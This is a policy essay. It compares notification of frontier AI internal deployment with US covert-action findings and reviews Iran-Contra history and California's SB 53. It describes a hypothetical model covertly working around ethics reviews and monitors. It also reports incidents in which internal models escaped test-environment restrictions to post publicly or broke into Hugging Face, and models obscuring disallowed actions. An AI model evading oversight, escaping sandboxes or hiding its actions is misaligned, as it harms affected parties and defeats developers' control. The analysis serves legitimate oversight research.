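# Covert Action Findings as a Model for Notifying Government of Internal AI Use

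## Why the internal use of unreleased AI models is hard to see

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model only inside the company that developed it. It usually comes before a public release, though sometimes no release follows. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which US laws and bills define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these models for their own coding and research weeks or months before customers can use them. During that time, government officials know roughly what the developer chooses to tell them about a model, apart from some periodic summaries that state laws have begun to require. One possible remedy is a notice, a written and signed statement to government that the developer will use a powerful model internally. The value of such a notice depends on what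 happens during this internal use.

### From training to release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internally deployed models, which already perform tasks and produce value for the company, from models still under development.

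Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates these stages. The model is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and early signs of its ability worried the company. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. The company made an early version available for internal use on February 24, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, followed on April 7. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access only to a limited set of partners, for cyber defence.

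In practice, testing and use overlap. Developers find out what a model can do partly by working with it (known as dogfooding), and an evaluation may give a model more freedom than an employee's daily work would. The more serious of the two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 happened during a test, so a strict reading of "internal use" might leave it out.

### How internal models differ from released ones

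A released chatbot is trained to refuse harmful requests and has filters and limits on what it can access. Versions used inside the company can lack much of this. Researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Anthropic made one of Mythos Preview and ran some of its weapons-risk tests on it. An internal model may also be allowed to do things that no customer's copy can, such as change the company's code, run programs on its servers or start training runs. Some employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, which Kwon and Casper count as a risk whether the employee means harm or words the instructions badly.

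Outsiders mostly have to guess how much access and freedom any given company gives its internal models. Stix and colleagues conceded in 2025 that no public evidence showed what access these models had, and offered their own list as what was conceivable. A little evidence has come out since. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it was using Mythos Preview quite broadly, often with more freedom to act and less frequent human involvement than it gave earlier models. It did so because the model had proved reliable. That is a sensible reason, but giving models more freedom as they prove reliable also reduces human oversight.

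The most distinctive internal use is work on the next model. Transformer's July 2026 news analysis, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, cites company figures that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code and that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. These figures measure activity rather than discovery. According to extracts in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use, but the claims did not hold up on inspection. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet compress two years of research progress into one, although it was less sure of its assessment of this risk than it had been with any earlier model.

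Outsiders can see very little of how companies use unreleased AI models internally. Once a model is released, users report its faults, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal use produces none of this information. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting problem as circular, because regulators need information to oversee a system, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

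Stix and colleagues argue that a developer that can automate its researchers' work may gain more by keeping its best model private than by selling it, and that competitors cannot learn from a model they have never seen. They admit they have only limited evidence that this has already begun. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, but that delay seems to have come from caution rather than rivalry.

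### Loss of control, and power in a few hands

A notice would be useful if it let people outside the company see risks in advance. Stix and colleagues focus on two risks, one of which is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. In their account, this happens through "scheming", their term for an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

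Suppose a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model succeeds at first, perhaps by cutting the cost of training by two-thirds, so the company grants it more autonomy and computing power. Then it encounters ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective. Quietly working around those obstacles produces better results, so the company's rewards reinforce this behavior. By the time anyone notices, copies of the model may be running throughout the company, with access to the systems that should be monitoring them.

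Rapid progress would make internal use harder to detect, as a worked example in the study illustrates. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a given level of performance requires. By one estimate it improves about threefold a year, reaching E₀ × 3^t after t years, where E₀ is the starting level. Suppose that internal AI researchers raise the yearly factor to nine, giving E₀ × 9^t. An ordinary year's progress then takes half a year, since 9^t = 3 when t = 1/2. (The study calls this tripling the rate of progress, but a year's progress in half a year is a doubling.) Because the gain comes from better software, the company does not need to build a new data centre that would reveal it. The ninefold figure is an assumption for illustration, and the conclusion depends on it.

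The whole chain is hypothetical. As of 2025, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming, in controlled settings. Anthropic reported milder conduct in the same direction, with rare instances of its models taking clearly disallowed actions and still rarer ones in which a model seemed to obscure what it had done.

The other risk does not require a misbehaving model. A few people at the top of a company could have unrestricted access to a system that nobody else knows exists and use it for their own ends. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a handful of trusted researchers whose purposes may be harmless at first but gradually change. They use the model to generate persuasive material, find psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes, and in the extreme case they use it against an elected government. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk.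 A sufficiently capable model could do their work, leaving far fewer people in a position to object.

No case in the public accounts discussed here fits that description, though a successful small-scale abuse might well leave no public trace. Transformer raises the more ordinary possibility of a malicious employee using an internal model to pass its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a foreign government. A notice is a weak safeguard against abuse from the top, because the people who sign it may be the people it should expose. It would still force them either to reveal that the model exists or to be responsible for a false or missing filing.

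### What outsiders knew, and when

The public learned of Mythos Preview by accident. On March 26, 2026, thirty days into its internal use, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan described a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a small group of early-access customers was already testing the model (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The system card came out forty-two days after internal use began, which fits the "at least six weeks" that Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues give for the period in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports did not cover Mythos Preview during that time, since the most recent one stopped at an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

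Parts of government knew more than the public did. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and the Miami Herald reported that the company briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities before the limited release. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of large technology companies about a week before the rollout. None of these accounts describes a briefing as early as February, and Anthropic apparently decided when officials heard about the model.

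OpenAI's disclosure was slower. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, revealed that the same model had been told to post certain results only to the company's internal Slack, but had got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and restored limited internal use, all before it told the public about the incidents. Transformer puts the delay between the posting and the disclosure at ten weeks or more. Other entrants in the public contest the model had been working on saw its method and built on it, but they could not tell from the posting that a safeguard had failed.

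OpenAI defends its approach by arguing that limited, monitored use revealed failures its earlier tests had missed, and that it could then pause use and fix them. This is a good argument for using models internally before release, but it has little bearing on whether a regulator should have known at the time.

In the other case, the victim, a platform called Hugging Face that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) stated that its own models were responsible, including an unreleased one more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treated this as separate from the GitHub incident of the day before. Three days later executives elsewhere in the industry were still asking for details, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*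 (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI did not say until July 28 that the unreleased model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

OpenAI published the full chronology on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July. A security alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, which connected OpenAI's models to the break-in the next day.

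A duty to notify that began at release would never have covered this prototype. OpenAI's leaders could not have reported in June a danger they had not yet recognised, but before the cyber evaluations started they could have reported that the model existed and that the company was about to run it with reduced safeguards. A notice would contain that kind of information, though it is far from clear that an official could have done anything useful with it. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

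### The comparison with covert action

US law already has a procedure for telling a few people about something that must stay secret. Covert action is government activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its own role. A statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, requires the President to make a written finding that the action is necessary and to report it in confidence to members of Congress. Internal deployment is also secret by design, a few people decide on it, and its effects can be hard to reverse. (OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its prototype, but it could not undo the intrusion.) This is an analogy, and no US law or bill appears to use the finding as its template. Researchers on internal deployment have used other comparisons. Stix and colleagues look mainly to the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and in a footnote they quote a comparison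 to wartime codebreakers, whose advantage depended on how few people understood what they could do. Kwon and Casper point to the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and to the trial data that drug companies must submit. Those comparisons suggest inspection and technical review. A finding is more limited, since it is a signed decision that a few outsiders may read but not repeat. Congress also designed it for a President whose operations it funds, and AI companies get their money in other ways.

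## How covert action findings work and where they have failed

Until 1974, no statute required the President to tell Congress about a covert action. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) gives the example of 1953, when President Eisenhower had the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) arrange the overthrow of Iran's elected government and did not have to report it to Congress. Many members preferred this arrangement. According to *Intelligence Oversight* (Conner, 1993), Senator Allen Ellender, who chaired the subcommittee for intelligence spending, reportedly avoided the details of the CIA's budget because he was afraid of talking in his sleep. Congress began to legislate after newspapers reported on covert operations in Southeast Asia and CIA spying on antiwar activists at home. The finding developed over the next seventeen years, mostly in response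 to failures.

### From Hughes-Ryan to the 1991 Act

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974 created the finding. It barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action unless the President found the operation important to national security and described it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". Congress did not define that phrase. *Covert Action* (Cumming, 2006), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, counts six committees that qualified for these reports. There were eight by the late 1970s, after the Senate and the House had each set up an intelligence committee.

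In 1980 Congress narrowed reporting to the two intelligence committees, made notice before an operation the norm, and let the President limit the most sensitive reports to eight congressional leaders. *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on a later reform bill, acknowledges that the drafters of the 1980 law deliberately left parts of it ambiguous to get the executive branch to agree.

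The Iran-Contra affair showed how much discretion that wording left. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, and officials used some of the proceeds to supply the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. In 1987, after the affair became public, President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD 286, that required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones. A later President could revoke it without asking Congress. Officials could also overlook such a directive. Reagan's chief of staff, Donald Regan, told Senate investigators that he had not known of the earlier directive in force during the arms sales.

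Congress therefore wanted a statute, and in 1988 the Senate passed a bill with a firm 48-hour deadline for notice, but the House never voted on it. Both chambers passed a different bill in 1990. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, which Conner describes as the first veto of an intelligence authorisation bill. Congress changed the provisions he disliked, and he signed the new version on August 14, 1991. Congress tightened the reporting rules in 2010, but the basic design dates from 1991.

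### The written determination

The rules are now in 50 U.S.C. 3093, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The President may authorise a covert action only after determining that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the 1991 Act, *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991), Congress included the word "identifiable" so that Presidents would think their objectives through before approving an operation rather than contrive them afterwards.

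The determination must be in writing. If the United States has to act immediately and there is no time to draft a finding, officials must record the President's decision in writing when he makes it and turn that record into a finding within 48 hours. The committee wanted to prevent a subordinate from claiming later, with only his own word as evidence, that the President had given oral approval. Outside this emergency procedure, a finding may not authorise any part of a covert action that has already happened.

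Congress wrote both rules with the Iran arms sales in mind. In November 1985 the CIA helped Israel ship HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. No finding covered the agency's help. When John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, learned of the flight, he insisted on one. On December 5 Reagan signed a document that approved what officials had already done and directed the agency not to inform Congress. John Poindexter, who became national security adviser that month, told congressional investigators in 1987 that he had torn up the signed original in November 1986 because it would embarrass the President. An unsigned draft survived at the CIA.

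The special congressional committees that investigated Iran-Contra rejected retroactive approval for findings. In recommendations that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reprinted in 1988, they argued that a finding exists to make the President decide before anyone acts, so a later signature defeats its purpose. By that standard, it would be no defense of the document to say that the President did approve the shipment and only the paperwork was late. Commercial law is more lenient, since an employer can ratify a contract that an employee had no authority to make.

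Poindexter's destruction of the signed original also shows why a rule requiring written findings needs a second rule about who receives copies. A document that only its signer holds is weak evidence against him. Section 3093 now requires the President to give the chairman of each intelligence committee a signed copy of every reported finding. Destroying the original would have been pointless under this rule, but only if the White House had reported the finding.

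### Who takes part, and which laws still apply

A finding must name every department, agency or other government entity that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. Routine help, such as refuelling an aircraft, does not count. The requirement closes a gap in the 1974 law, which covered only the CIA. President Reagan had extended the finding requirement to the rest of the government by executive order in 1981, but the National Security Council (NSC) staff, a group of White House advisers, still ran its own operations during Iran-Contra. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that leaving the extension out of the statute had created an opportunity for abuse.

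The finding must also state whether the President expects to use a third party outside the government's control, such as a foreign state or a private arms dealer. It need not identify that party, though the committees may ask for more information. A sentence in the 1990 bill would have gone further by treating even a request to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action. Bush gave this as his main reason for refusing to sign the bill. He argued that diplomats would not know which conversations they had to report, and that foreign governments might stop discussing some subjects. After he objected, Congress dropped the sentence.

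A finding also may not authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. A separate clause prohibits covert actions intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media in the United States. The ban on violating statutes is narrower than it first appears because, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained in its 1991 report, some statutes apply by their own terms only to certain programmes. For example, a limit on the Defense Department's open arms transfers would not apply to the CIA's covert transfers, even if the CIA got the weapons from the Defense Department.

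This is uncomfortably close to what the Reagan administration had done. On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed a new finding that authorised the CIA to transfer missiles to Iran, although he and his advisers knew that Congress had restricted open arms sales there. In 1988 the committee complained that the finding had evaded those restrictions, and it proposed making sure that Congress heard of such decisions immediately. By 1991 it was asking the intelligence committees to scrutinise any case of this kind closely. The rule against illegal acts therefore depends in practice on the reporting rules, because someone outside the executive branch has to see the finding and ask which laws it avoids.

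### Reporting before the action starts

Section 3093 sets two separate deadlines. The 48-hour limit applies only to putting an oral decision in writing. The table shows when Congress must receive the written version.

| Situation | Who must hear | When | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Both intelligence committees | After approval and before the action starts | The report must be in writing |
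| Extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests | The Gang of Eight, and any other congressional leaders the President adds | Before the action starts | Written reasons for limiting access; within 180 days, access for both full committees or new written reasons |
| No notice beforehand | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | A statement of reasons for the lack of prior notice |

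Early notice is meant to let the committees offer advice while the President can still take it. According to the 1991 report, a President would defeat this purpose by approving an operation but not telling Congress until just before it began. Officials may plan and gather information before a finding exists, but they may not start the action.

Reagan's administration kept the January 1986 finding from everyone in Congress, including the committees and the eight leaders, for about ten months while the missiles went to Iran. During that time the CIA continued to negotiate with the Senate committee about better reporting. In June 1986 William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, signed an agreement that, according to Cumming, promised the committee prior notice whenever the agency was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time in a continuing operation.

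A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales in early November 1986. Casey testified to the Senate committee on November 21. Four days later the Attorney General announced that money from the sales had gone to the Contras.

The administration argued that its silence was legal. Officials held back notice until the operation was over because a leak could have endangered the hostages, and they maintained that notice after the end would still be "timely". Charles Cooper, an Assistant Attorney General, went further in a memorandum of December 1986, concluding that the President had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify. The risk of a leak was real, but every covert action would suffer from a leak, so the same reasoning would justify silence about all of them.

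Some evidence also suggests that Congress could hear about dangerous operations without compromising them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 1988 that, since 1980, the executive branch had given prior notice in every case, including operations that put lives at risk, except those connected with Iran-Contra. However, the committee could count only the operations it had heard about.

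The 1988 bill would have required the President to notify someone in Congress within 48 hours of approving a covert action, with no exceptions. In the gravest cases he could have told just four leaders, provided that he reconsidered the restriction every week. NSDD 286 had only required an NSC planning group to review a delay at least every ten days, and the group could renew the delay indefinitely. The Justice Department objected to any fixed deadline because it thought the Constitution might entitle a President to keep a very sensitive operation secret for longer.

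Congress and the President never settled this disagreement. In letters to the intelligence committees, Bush wrote that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and notice "within a few days" in the rest. He would base any longer delay on his constitutional powers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected the Cooper memorandum and adopted "within a few days" as its own reading of the law, but acknowledged that Congress could not take away by statute a power the Constitution gave the President. Robert Gates, whom Bush nominated to head the CIA in 1991, said he would contemplate resigning if a President withheld notice for more than a few days, according to *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Cumming, 2010).

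The statute still uses the phrase "in a timely fashion", which Reagan's lawyers stretched to cover ten months. Anyone who drafts a deadline for AI developers will have to choose between a phrase like this and a fixed number of days. Officials have accepted a fixed number for other kinds of intelligence activity. They generally have 14 days after determining that an activity is reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). An agency can still postpone the deadline by taking longer to make that determination.

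Cumming reads the statute to mean that a President who gives no prior notice must then inform both full committees and can no longer limit the news to the Gang of Eight. This would give a secretive President a reason to report early. In its 1991 explanation, however, the Senate committee treated limiting notice to the Gang of Eight as an option for late notice too.

### New operations under an old finding

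A President might report a finding on time and then let the operation grow beyond what anyone in Congress had pictured, as happened in Nicaragua. In early 1984 the CIA, which was supporting the Contras under an existing finding, had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. The agency's director, William Casey, mentioned the mines to the Senate Intelligence Committee in March, after the operation had begun, in a single sentence of a long briefing. The committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, realised only in April that the CIA itself was responsible. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the agency's role at about the same time, and Goldwater sent Casey a furious letter.

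Casey could say that he had told the committee, and the law did not clearly require a separate report for each step in a programme that Congress already knew about. In June 1984 he signed an agreement requiring separate prior notice of any activity within an existing programme that was significant in itself, for example because it was politically sensitive, used American personnel or had required the President's approval. Some notices still arrived too late, and the committee asked for specific time limits. That request led to the idea of the 48-hour deadline.

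The 1991 Act turned the agreement into law. The President must report any significant change in an approved covert action, and any significant undertaking under an existing finding, in the same way as a new finding. In 2010 Congress listed six things for him to consider when judging significance:

- a significant risk of loss of life;
- an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research and development;
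- the expenditure of significant funds or other resources;
- a duty to notify Congress under the separate rules on intelligence funding;
- a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods;
- a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity leaked.

Two of these concern money, but three concern harm that could follow, so even a cheap activity can count as significant. As the mines showed, a modest part of a programme can have large consequences. The list does not stop officials from mentioning a significant activity in a single sentence of a long briefing. Requiring written notice helps because a reader can go back to a document, but officials can bury a fact in a document too.

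### Operations that never reached Congress

In 2007 the House intelligence committee disclosed, without describing the operation, that the intelligence agencies had recently failed to report a significant covert action. The disclosure came in its report on the 2008 intelligence authorisation bill. The committee called the failure a violation of the National Security Act. The agencies said it was inadvertent, but the committee said it was deeply troubled either way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*.

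If the agencies' explanation was true, the case is in some ways more instructive than Iran-Contra, because a large organisation with lawyers, established procedures and decades of practice apparently forgot to file without anyone scheming. The committee responded by proposing that the CIA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, audit every covert action programme at least once every three years. Auditors can look for unreported operations without relying on the people who should have reported them. But President George W. Bush vetoed the bill containing this proposal in March 2008 because of its limits on interrogation methods.

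A second omission surfaced in June 2009. Leon Panetta, CIA director since February, learned of a programme that the agency had begun after the September 11 attacks and had never reported to Congress. He cancelled it and briefed both intelligence committees the next day. The public heard of it in July, when members of the House committee released a letter about his briefing. Press accounts described a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had told the agency to keep the programme from Congress.

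It is less clear whether this broke the law. The teams had never carried out a mission, and defenders of the agency argued that the programme had not gone far enough to require notice. Section 3093 does allow for planning without notice. But the programme had existed in one form or another for nearly eight years, and throughout that time the agency alone decided that it was still only a plan. Congress found out because a new director arrived who had no stake in that decision.

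Officials can also avoid a finding by putting an operation in a different category. The legal definition of covert action excludes intelligence collection, traditional diplomacy, traditional law enforcement and traditional military activities. The military exclusion matters most. DeVine explains that the armed forces can conduct operations that resemble covert action without a finding if they act under a military commander in a current or expected conflict in which the overall American role is public. One type of operation that qualifies is called "operational preparation of the environment". Congress has complained that the military applies this label too broadly and so avoids the intelligence committees. The military has other overseers, but they often learn of an operation only after it has begun.

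Some exclusions are unavoidable, since without them the President would have to sign a finding even for routine spying and diplomacy. The weakness is that the officials who would have to report an operation also decide whether it is excluded.

### What eight members can do

The Gang of Eight consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress created the arrangement in 1980, during the Iranian hostage crisis. Earlier that year, President Carter had told neither intelligence committee in advance about the military's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Tehran, because he feared a leak. Most members reportedly understood his decision. Birch Bayh, who then chaired the Senate committee, took it as a sign of distrust and proposed that future Presidents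 tell a smaller group, so that at least someone in Congress would know.

The arrangement is a sensible compromise in principle. Its supporters fairly point out that the eight include the most powerful people in Congress, who can take their concerns straight to the President and work to cut off an operation's funding. But members also need a way to judge the operations they hear about. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* say that the eight cannot take notes, consult their own lawyers or discuss the matter with other members of their committees. They also say that Presidents have used the procedure too often, and have sometimes told members too little for serious oversight to be possible.

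In 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret programme to intercept communications without warrants. He wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter so that he could later prove he had objected. The programme continued, and the executive branch could truthfully say it had informed him.

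That briefing also had a doubtful legal basis. The statute provides the Gang of Eight procedure for covert actions, but Presidents have also used restricted briefings for other intelligence programmes. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention and interrogation programme had been a covert action, so in his view neither should have gone only to the Gang of Eight. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that this conflicted with what Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had said about the detention programme. Years afterwards, senior officials disagreed about which reporting rules had applied.

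In 2009, the House intelligence committee tried to abolish the arrangement and let the committees decide for themselves how to restrict the most sensitive briefings. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for smaller changes in 2010. The President must now give written reasons for a restriction, and must do so again every 180 days to keep it in place. He must also tell every member of the two committees that a restricted finding exists, describe it in general terms, and record which members received the finding and when.

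These changes make it harder for a President to restrict a finding to eight members of Congress indefinitely, and harder for anyone to dispute later who knew about it, but they do not give the eight members a lawyer or a technical adviser. It is also unclear whether Presidents follow the procedure as Congress intended. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could not establish from the public record whether Presidents had generally used the procedure only for highly sensitive covert actions, or whether they had always explained why they were using it.

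### No veto, but control of the money

Section 3093 does not let Congress stop a covert action by rejecting a finding. Senator Howard Baker ensured this in 1980 by successfully pushing for a provision stating that the President did not need Congress's approval. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said in 1988 that it sought no veto, "only an effective voice in the process", and accepted that a President could go ahead even if every member objected.

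Advice can influence covert action, but only if the executive branch is willing to take it. In the early 1980s the same committee reported that the executive branch had modified some covert programmes to take account of its views. A President who hears unanimous opposition from members of both parties also learns how the operation will look if it becomes public.

Congress's main power over covert action is its control of funding. Section 3094 of the same title prohibits any government department or agency from spending money on a covert action until the President has issued a finding, so an operation without one violates spending law as well as procedure. The section also prohibits the intelligence agencies from spending money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. The CIA can usually start a new operation from a contingency reserve without a new vote, but it must ask Congress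 to refill the reserve each year, and members who oppose an operation can argue against doing so. If only the Gang of Eight has been told about the operation, those eight members must first tell their committees what they are objecting to.

Congress used this power directly in Nicaragua, through a series of laws named after Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee. In December 1982 it prohibited the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money to overthrow Nicaragua's government. The administration replied that its purpose was to stop arms reaching rebels in El Salvador, and carried on. For fiscal year 1984 Congress replaced the purpose test with a $24 million spending ceiling. In October 1984, after the harbour mining, it cut off military support for the Contras by the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities".

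White House officials found other money and people to supply the Contras. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the NSC staff, organised a private network. Saudi Arabia contributed about $32 million, wealthy Americans also gave money, and the network added part of the profit from the Iranian arms sales. Defenders of the scheme argued that the ban did not apply to the NSC staff because it was not an intelligence agency, and that Congress had restricted only money it had appropriated. The Boland Amendments cut off official funds but did not stop the operation, because the people running it did not need those funds. This problem would be even greater with a private company.

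Congress had suspicions well before it had proof. Newspapers reported on North's activities in the summer of 1985, and the House intelligence committee asked the White House about them. Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, assured members in writing that his staff had obeyed the law. The denials held until October 5, 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the network's cargo planes and captured a surviving crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. The following month, Justice Department officials found a memorandum in North's office that revealed the link to the Iranian money.

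The 1991 Act addressed several of these evasions. The finding requirement now applies to every part of the government, whatever the source of the money, and a finding must disclose any plan for outside parties to fund the action. The ban on spending without a finding covers money "otherwise available to" a department as well as money Congress appropriated. These rules would make a scheme like North's much harder to defend in court, but they would do little to reveal one, because an official who wants to hide an operation from Congress will not write a finding that describes its secret donors.

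People who studied the affair disagreed about whether it called for new rules. The Iran-Contra committees concluded that it resulted from individuals failing to observe the law, not from flaws in the law. Conner agrees, and sees the 1991 Act as giving a statutory basis to practices that already worked. Their explanation is convincing for McFarlane's false assurances, which no redrafting would have prevented. It is less convincing for the ten months of silence about Iran, because the administration's lawyers defended that silence with the statute's own words. Better drafting could have removed that defense, but Congress left it available.

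Section 3093 contains no penalty for a missing finding or a late report. While the Senate was considering the 1988 reforms, one senator proposed a mandatory jail term for false statements to Congress, but the 1991 Act did not include it. Prosecutors in the Iran-Contra cases relied on other laws and won convictions for offences such as obstructing Congress, withholding information from it and destroying documents. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because Congress had promised both men that prosecutors would not use their testimony to the investigating committees against them. In December 1992 President Bush pardoned McFarlane and five other officials.

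## What AI developers must already report about internal use

No US federal law generally requires an AI developer to tell the government when it discovers that a model behaves dangerously. According to a September 16, 2026 explainer from CNA, a Singapore news outlet, companies have no broad duty to disclose deceptive conduct or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Some general business laws do apply. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. But a developer may not have to report a worrying test result that involves no data breach and does not affect investors or customers.

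California already requires large AI developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has detailed rules for powerful models, but it is unclear whether they cover models that a company uses only internally.

### The summary that California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The main duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

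Whenever a large developer assesses whether using its frontier models internally could lead to catastrophe, it must summarise the assessment for the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives to the office in writing. The office does not have to agree to the schedule. A developer that fails to send a summary faces a civil penalty.

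This duty to tell government about internal use applies whether or not the developer ever releases the model, but it requires much less than a finding does. The developer need not name the model, give the date employees started using it, describe their purposes or list the systems it can reach. The obligation to assess anything comes indirectly, from the safety framework that each large developer must publish and follow, rather than from the clause itself. How much a developer has to summarise therefore depends largely on what it has promised to assess.

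The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summary further. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
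- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition readily covers a model that escapes its developer's control, but it mostly excludes an executive who uses a private model to manipulate people or gather power, because the executive oversees what the model does and the scheme may involve no weapon. A company could therefore send a complete and truthful summary that omits this kind of abuse.

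A periodic summary can also arrive late without breaking any rule. Suppose Anthropic had sent California a summary on February 23, 2026, the day before it made Claude Mythos Preview available internally, and had followed a three-month schedule. The next summary would have been due on May 23, more than six weeks after Anthropic published the model's system card.

The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The law is less clear about what the office should do with them. It requires the office to review reports of safety incidents, but has no such requirement for the summaries. It also lets the office and the state's Attorney General pass incident reports and certain employee complaints to the legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the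 summaries. The office might therefore hold the only official account of a risk that matters far beyond California, with no clear way to send it on.

### Public frameworks and release reports

The summaries are based on a public framework in which a large developer describes how it handles catastrophic risk. Three of the framework's required topics concern models that the public cannot use. The developer must explain how it secures unreleased model weights against theft or tampering, how it manages risks from internal use (including a model getting around oversight), and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

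The developer must comply with its own framework, so a published promise becomes a legal obligation. A company that promised to test every model before wide internal use and then skipped a test would be breaking state law. However, the company decides what to promise, and the framework describes general methods rather than particular models, so a reader could learn how a developer would decide to start using a powerful model internally without learning that it had recently done so.

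California does require developers to publish a report on each model before or when they deploy it. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and, for large developers, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. But the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI would not have had to publish a report on the research prototype involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, since it never meant to release that model.

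### When something has already gone wrong

SB 53 also requires all frontier developers, large or not, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, so an official could first learn of an unreleased model from an incident report.

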